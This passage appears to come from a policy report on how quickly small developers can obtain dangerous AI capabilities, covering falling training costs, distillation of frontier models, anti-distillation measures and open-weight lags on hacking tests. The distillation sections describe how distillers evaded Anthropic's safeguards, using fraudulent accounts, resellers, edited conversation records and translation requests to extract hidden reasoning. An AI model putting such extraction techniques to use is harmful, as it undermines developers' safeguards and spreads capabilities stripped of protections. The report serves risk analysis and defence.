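The falling cost in the last column is the access effect, and the rising scores are the performance effect. The rich developer gets the dangerous ability first and always stays 30 points ahead, but the poor developer gets the same ability three years later. Both camps can find support for their view in this table, which is one reason the debate persists.

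The delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the annual fall in cost. If costs fall 8.4-fold a year, the central estimate including cheaper chips, a thousandfold difference in budget gives a delay of 3.2 years. If methods improve only 2× a year and chip prices fall at the same rate as before, the delay is 6.7 years. For a hundredfold difference, both delays are a third shorter.

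Rich developers' budgets, treated as constant so far, have risen sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI argues that better methods have encouraged this growth by raising the performance a very large training run can achieve, which makes the run more worthwhile. It expects this effect to continue as long as more capable AI opens new markets, and to reverse if demand becomes saturated.

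If the rich developer in the example triples its spending each year, its lead grows by almost 5 points a year, and it reaches 100 after about eight months instead of a year. The poor developer still gets there in year 4, because that date depends only on its own budget and on how fast costs fall. A spending race among the leaders therefore gives society more warning but doesn't delay when others reach a given level. It could bring that date forward if the leaders publish their research or it leaks.

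Secrecy slows small developers down. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips, which outsiders can use only later or at a higher price. If the poor developer learns of each improvement a year late, it reaches 100 in year 5. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published many of their methods, which limits how much the leaders can gain from secrecy.

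The model also covers only one route to a capability, which is training an AI model from scratch. A developer that can download a finished model, or train its own on a stronger model's answers, does not have to wait until year 4.

### Would small budgets eventually catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even the performance gap will shrink, because each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. They start from a well-known formula for how a language model's prediction error, or loss, depends on training compute:

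L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while a leading developer starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and training methods that improve 2.8× a year. No amount of compute can reduce a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable.

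The gap in loss between the two developers first widens and then narrows. At the start, each spends $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP and puts both 0.85 above the minimum loss. The gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when the meek developer is 0.42 above the minimum and the leader 0.22. After ten years, the meek developer is 0.10 above the minimum and the leader 0.01. The leader then spends more than $300 million on a run, over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, for an advantage of about 0.09. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the gap takes about a decade to peak.

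Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, though, and that skill harms nobody by itself. A tiny improvement in average loss may also hide a large improvement on rare, important passages. For example, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict the few words in a large body of text that depend on it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson raise this problem themselves. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by practising tasks instead of imitating human text. Developers now produce much of the progress through such practice. A small difference in skill may also decide a contest between two models.

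Their data are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1.00 per million tokens to use, the best have come much closer to the best models overall on a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning. That shows the gap narrowing for people who use models on a limited budget, but it doesn't show the same for people who train them. For training, they had to use a model's size as a rough stand-in for compute, and the gap between smaller models and the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

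*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that whether the gap between leader and follower closes depends heavily on how ability is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap must eventually vanish, because the leader cannot score above the limit while the follower keeps improving. If the measure has no limit, the gap usually persists or grows. It vanishes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

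A weaker model can catch up with a stronger one on one measure while falling further behind on another. Suppose the weaker model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and the stronger one on 0.1%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the weaker model succeeds about 90% of the time and the stronger one about 99%, so most users would hardly notice the difference. But the weaker model can complete tasks of only about 69 steps half the time, while the stronger one can complete tasks of about 690 steps at the same rate. Similarly, in chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so spending more no longer buys an advantage over humans, but a stronger program can still beat a weaker one.

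Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to dangerous capabilities. Some harms depend on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Improvement beyond that threshold matters much less, and followers will eventually reach it. The leaders' advantage can last when a danger has no such ceiling or depends on being ahead of an opponent, as with the speed of a cyberattack, the number of targets and the ability to adapt to active defenders.

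Progress at the frontier doesn't settle whether small developers can reach dangerous capabilities. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a roughly straight line. This is evidence against the view that returns are already collapsing. But the index has no upper limit, and the leaders have increased their spending enormously to keep up the pace, so a straight line is compatible with models' scores converging on easier tests. The best downloadable models trailed the leaders by an average of only four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, but wealthy companies trained most of those downloadable models, so the small gap doesn't show what small developers can do.

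The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Pilz and colleagues accept that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. Both models allow a small developer to eventually reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, provided that costs keep falling and the developer keeps its budget. The models differ on whether large developers will still be ahead by then. If they are, they may be able to use their advantage for defence. If performance has converged, defenders have to rely on having more computing power, or on the attack being hard to carry out.

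### What already runs on a gaming computer

The cost of using a model has fallen at least as visibly as the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has dropped by about 5× to 10× a year. Competition between providers, better chips and better methods all contributed. This is the price of using somebody else's finished model, so it isn't direct evidence of who can train one.

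In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI asked how long it takes for the best models' performance to become available on a home computer. They looked for the best downloadable models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which they priced at under $2,500. They set the limit at 40 billion parameters for this card and 28 billion for its predecessor. If users compress the parameters to about half a byte each, a 40-billion-parameter model takes up about 22 of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves the rest for the text in progress and other overheads.

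They then fitted one trend line to the scores of these small models and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average lag between them. The lag was 7.4 months on a set of very hard science questions, 7.3 months on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 6.3 months on a combined index, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on which answers users prefer. By these measures, anyone with a gaming computer could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

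That probably understates the real delay. Small models are more likely to have been trained for popular benchmarks, as Somala and Emberson point out, so they may do less well on unfamiliar work. The calculation also leaves room for only about 8,000 tokens at a time, but reasoning models sometimes write 20,000 before they finish an answer, which takes more memory and leaves less for the model. The four measures also don't test any dangerous skills.

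More recent figures from another source, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, support this. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) compares small downloadable models with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, scored 42 on the company's index, the same as GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, matched GPT-5's low setting at 39. Both can run on a MacBook in compressed form. The small models matched these settings about eight months after GPT-5's release, but GPT-5 performs better on its highest setting, and the best closed models had reached 57 by then.

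The small models did worse than GPT-5 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. The small Qwen3.5 scored −42 and Gemma 4 scored −45, against −10 for GPT-5. A much larger version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. Small models have less room to store facts, and thinking for longer can't supply facts they never stored. On tasks that require using software tools and taking several steps, however, the small Qwen3.5 scored 55, against 46 for GPT-5 at its medium setting.

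This unevenness could affect which dangerous capabilities become available on home computers first. Attacks on computer systems depend heavily on trying things, reading the result and trying again, and small models have improved quickly at this. Help with biological weapons may depend more on obscure factual knowledge, where small models are weak. That weakness is modestly reassuring at best, because a user could partly make up for it by giving the model a search engine or a library of papers.

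People who work with these models expect the trend to continue. In a talk published by the conference series AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run the equivalent of GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models. Osman called the forecast conservative, but it is only his opinion.

Most of the small models in these comparisons came from large companies, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A small model can be expensive to train, because its developer may train it on far more data than its size would normally justify or on the output of a larger model. The 6-to-12-month delay therefore measures how soon a small developer can run a model with close to recent frontier performance. If the estimates above are roughly right, it would be years longer before a small developer could train such a model independently.

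## Can a smaller developer copy a leading model by training on its answers?

A small developer doesn't have to wait years for training costs to fall if it can train on the answers of another developer's finished model. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described doing this on a small scale. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

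### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model (the student) collects questions in an area it wants to improve. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then throws out answers that are wrong or badly written, which software can often do in mathematics and programming. Finally, it fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.

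In the original form of distillation, a student model learned from the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders can copy only the text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and prefers to call the modern practice "training on synthetic data".

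Learning from an answer takes less computation than discovering it, because discovery involves many failed attempts. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens. It writes about 5 million tokens to find one correct solution. A teacher model that can already solve the problem can supply a solution in 5,000 tokens, and the student model learns from every step of it. The developer can also keep the answer and use it again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

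### What it costs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and several smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts this at around 4 billion tokens. For a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for one pass through the data. Renting the chips for this would cost about $2,000 at the prices used earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much, which would cost about $10 million.

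DeepSeek owned the model that generated the training answers. Any other developer would have to run a copy of that model or buy its answers. Buying 4 billion tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million would cost $40,000, about 20 times as much as the training.

The $2,000 also excludes Alibaba's earlier spending on the student model. Alibaba reported pre-training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as R1 took. Distillation added reasoning skill to a model that already contained a great deal of knowledge, and DeepSeek could do it cheaply because Alibaba releases the model's parameters for free.

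The table shows scores for R1 and four models trained on its answers, according to Epoch AI. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
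| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student here kept most of R1's ability, while the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on the two harder tests. Even so, distillation seems to be a better way to make a small reasoning model than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. DeepSeek tried both, and the distilled models did better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter one also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

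### Three ways to catch up with less computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer at such a disadvantage might make up for it by using its computing power more efficiently.

A smaller developer could try to catch up by inventing better methods faster than the leaders do. A shortage of chips may push a company towards bold, efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced some. But testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and richer companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI expects poorer developers to have no net advantage in finding better methods, and possibly a disadvantage.

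A smaller developer can also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team's version scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original, and may have used half the training compute. Several developers also released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower still has to run experiments and train a new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The leader can also copy any methods the follower publishes. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap, though it doesn't estimate the gain.

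The third way, training on the leaders' outputs, helps followers most. Models trained on R1's outputs reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models would have needed, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. The saving is smaller across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

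A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold. If compute efficiency improves about sixfold a year, the follower's delay would fall from about 15 months to about six.

That estimate is for a company that wants to compete in every area. Epoch AI adds that a developer who needs only a narrow set of skills can save much more. Someone who wants a model for breaking into computers can ignore law, poetry and most languages, so the estimate probably understates how much distillation helps with a single dangerous capability.

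### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

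In September, Anthropic attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February cases, and the table applies that range to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
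|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's data would have a negligible effect on its next large model. Yet DeepSeek's total is not far below the 4 billion tokens used to train R1's student models, so a similar amount might be enough for a developer with narrower aims. At $10 per million tokens, collecting as much data as DeepSeek did would cost $15,000 to $38,000, while matching Alibaba's total would cost at least $15 million. Resellers charge less, but a small group still could not afford to copy a model on Alibaba's scale.

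On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, Asia Times reported. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three that Anthropic had already named. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies said the Chinese state was probably aware of the campaigns but offered no direct evidence that it was directing them.

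The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-owned Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the September claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. The companies seem to have said less. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters about its researchers' use of OpenAI models, and Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked about a separate claim that it had distilled American models.

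Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models, since some of their own researchers have published papers about it. The scale and effect are harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their account records. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial either. Nobody has published an experiment that would separate these causes, such as training the same model with and without the American data.

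### Do distilled models only look good on tests?

Kratsios argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on selected benchmarks. This is plausible because a developer can easily choose training questions that resemble popular tests, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's own "mini" models often share the weak factual recall of other small models. If high scores mostly reflect training on test-like questions, the copies are less dangerous than they look.

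In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), Noah Lebovic tested the argument on hacking skill. In each of ten scenarios, a model had to find and exploit a security flaw without human help, within a limit of 5 million or 25 million tokens. One of the flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Lebovic's team had found the flaws itself and had not made them public, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

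Z.ai's GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model Z.ai had allegedly distilled it from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus often outperformed Opus 4.6 too, and a small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat it in some scenarios. Lebovic accepts that the White House's claim had been true a few months earlier. The previous large Qwen model scored well on public benchmarks but did badly on this test, and the previous small one couldn't complete it at all.

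Ten scenarios are a small sample, and they cover only one kind of work. Lebovic acknowledges that the small Qwen model couldn't generally replace Opus 4.6, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM 5.1. How much of GLM 5.1's skill came from Claude is also unknown. If Z.ai developed most of it independently, the result is weak evidence about distillation, but it would show that a company with far less computing power can build a strong hacking model by other means.

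A student model can outperform its teacher, because it can learn from the best answers of several teachers and then train further without them. Lambert's example is Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once better than the larger Opus model then on sale, probably because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. Lebovic's test refutes the general claim that distilled models only look good on benchmarks. Weaker recall of obscure facts would hardly make an attacker's model less dangerous to a bank with an unpatched software flaw.

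### What limits the copying

The student model must be capable enough to learn from its teacher's answers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad range of skills. Training on a strong teacher's answers also sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

Distillation also can't replace all of the expensive training behind the best models. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and Interconnects points out that producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. A developer can use distillation to give its model a good start, but it still has to pay for much of the later training.

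Above all, copying requires that someone has already built the leading model and that the smaller developer can get access to it. A leading company could keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves fewer dangerous answers to copy. Refusals probably protect better against requests for weapon recipes than against the copying of general skills. The sample prompt that Anthropic published to illustrate a distillation campaign asks only for careful data analysis and looks harmless by itself. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Zhipu nevertheless distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

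### The crackdown of late 2026

Anthropic reported on 12 October that, on early evidence, its new defences had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on a software engineering test and the second 71.8%. Full reasoning clearly helps, but the student trained on summaries also did well. Without a score from before the training, it is hard to say how much either student learned from Claude.

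Anthropic no longer lets new customers edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out Claude's hidden reasoning. Automatic filters block other attempts, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. It also warned that distillers could move to a less protected company's models.

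A cut of 90 to 99% may still leave enough data for some purposes. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. If the same cut applied to that total, 1 to 10 billion would remain, and the smaller models trained on R1's answers needed about 4 billion. The defences probably hinder companies that want to copy many skills more than someone who wants to copy one.

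The first reported effect on a large developer came in November, when Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released the smaller GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, but that forecast concerns a new American chip rule that took effect on 19 November and is not evidence that defences against distillation work. One delayed model and one anonymous explanation are weak evidence so far, although they fit Kratsios' further argument, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"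 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that abilities built on distillation may not hold up as detection improves.

None of these measures protects an open-weight teacher. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 or a newer downloadable model privately, collect as much of its reasoning as they like, and train a student on it without any company being able to cut off their access. Small developers can therefore keep training on each strong open release, even if the best closed models become much harder to copy.

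Distillation mainly lowers the cost of reproducing a capability, which is one of the five steps from capability to harm. For a narrow skill and a good free base model, that cost can fall from millions of dollars to tens of thousands. Being the first to develop a capability costs as much as before, because distillation requires a teacher model that already has it. Distillation also doesn't reveal the teacher's parameters, so it is usually an imperfect substitute for obtaining a copy. The skill becomes cheaper to run, since the student model is often small enough for a single server or even a home computer. Distillation doesn't change the material barriers to an attack, but a distilled model may lack the safeguards that would have stopped its teacher from helping.

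## How far do downloadable models trail the best closed ones?

A small developer may not have to train or copy a strong model, because it can download one for free. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model so far. How much such a release matters depends on how closely it follows the best closed models. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

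### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag can be measured by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on a test, or on an index that combines several tests, and counting the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index whose scale stays the same over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's parameters came out.

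The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time its lag had reached 93 days. Open-weight models therefore look closer to the best closed ones when the lag is measured on the day of a release, and further behind when it is measured just before one. Before K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers had gone about three months without a flagship release, while American developers had released several (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Artificial Analysis calculated that the release of K3.1 Pro would cut the gap on its main index from 12 points to 3.

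The lag also measures only the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. It doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index.

### General ability

Epoch AI avoids the problem of timing by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On its capabilities index, the lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

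These numbers look inconsistent at first, because at the index's usual pace of about 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take almost seven months (8/14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a match. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably somewhat weaker can still pass. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The 8-point gap is also a comparison of best estimates. The lenient figure is useful for planning defences because it gives the date by which an open-weight model could plausibly have caught up.

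The remaining month or so probably arises because the leading score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 7.8 points higher, equal to more than six and a half months of progress at the usual pace. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out only five months earlier. It was already almost two points above Kimi's score on the day of its release, and that margin does not add to the lag.

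The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which is nearly twice the usual pace. At that pace, a model four months behind the frontier trails by about 9 points, compared with fewer than 5 at the usual pace.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't train for. DeepSeek's own results, for example, suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the model eight months behind, using nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results.

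DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a published set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

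The result was similar for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era. But three eras allow only two such comparisons, which are weak evidence of a trend. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3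 in July 2026, with no obvious direction. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated an earlier narrowing and concluded that open-weight models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found them 93 days behind on that date.

### Hacking ability

General ability is only a rough guide to danger. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus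 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps that must be completed in order and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

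The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker on a small budget could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro dozens of times for the price of one run with Opus, although retrying wouldn't help with a step the model can never complete.

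Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out later that month. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. The agencies also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target, which Kimi K3 never did and the leading models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

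In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, gives a slightly shorter lag for building complete software exploits without human help. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a downloadable model could do this about five months after Anthropic announced the first closed model that could.

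The table compares the estimates. Where CAISI named an equivalent closed model but gave no lag, the figure is the time between the two models' releases.

| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | general ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general ability, average for 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
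| July 2026 | CAISI | general ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | simulated network attack | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | general ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

A reasonable summary of these estimates is that in 2026 downloadable models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months, with the higher figures coming mostly from private tests and long tasks. Defenders with early access to the best closed models have about that long to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model. All the estimates are far shorter than the years of delay that would clearly favour the concentration view.

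### Why the lag is longer on long attacks

As with the error rates of 1% and 0.1% compared earlier, small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure. Over 32 steps, the average number it completes is

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps implies that p is about 92%. Kimi K3's average of 17 implies about 96%, and the leading American models' average of 28.5 implies about 99.3%. On single steps, Kimi K3 would trail the leaders by less than four percentage points, a difference that could easily go undetected in a set of 70 short tasks.

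This explains why the scores spread out, but not fully why the lag is longer. If two models were equally good at every step, they would also do equally well over 32 steps, and both kinds of test would give the same lag. The longer lag therefore suggests either that short tasks don't capture some differences in skill, or that long attacks also require abilities such as keeping to a plan and recovering from mistakes. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks.

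The steps also differ in difficulty. If every step were equally hard, Kimi K3 should have completed the attack in about a quarter of its runs and the leaders in about 80% of theirs, but both did so less often. The trade publication TechInformed points out that the later stages need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

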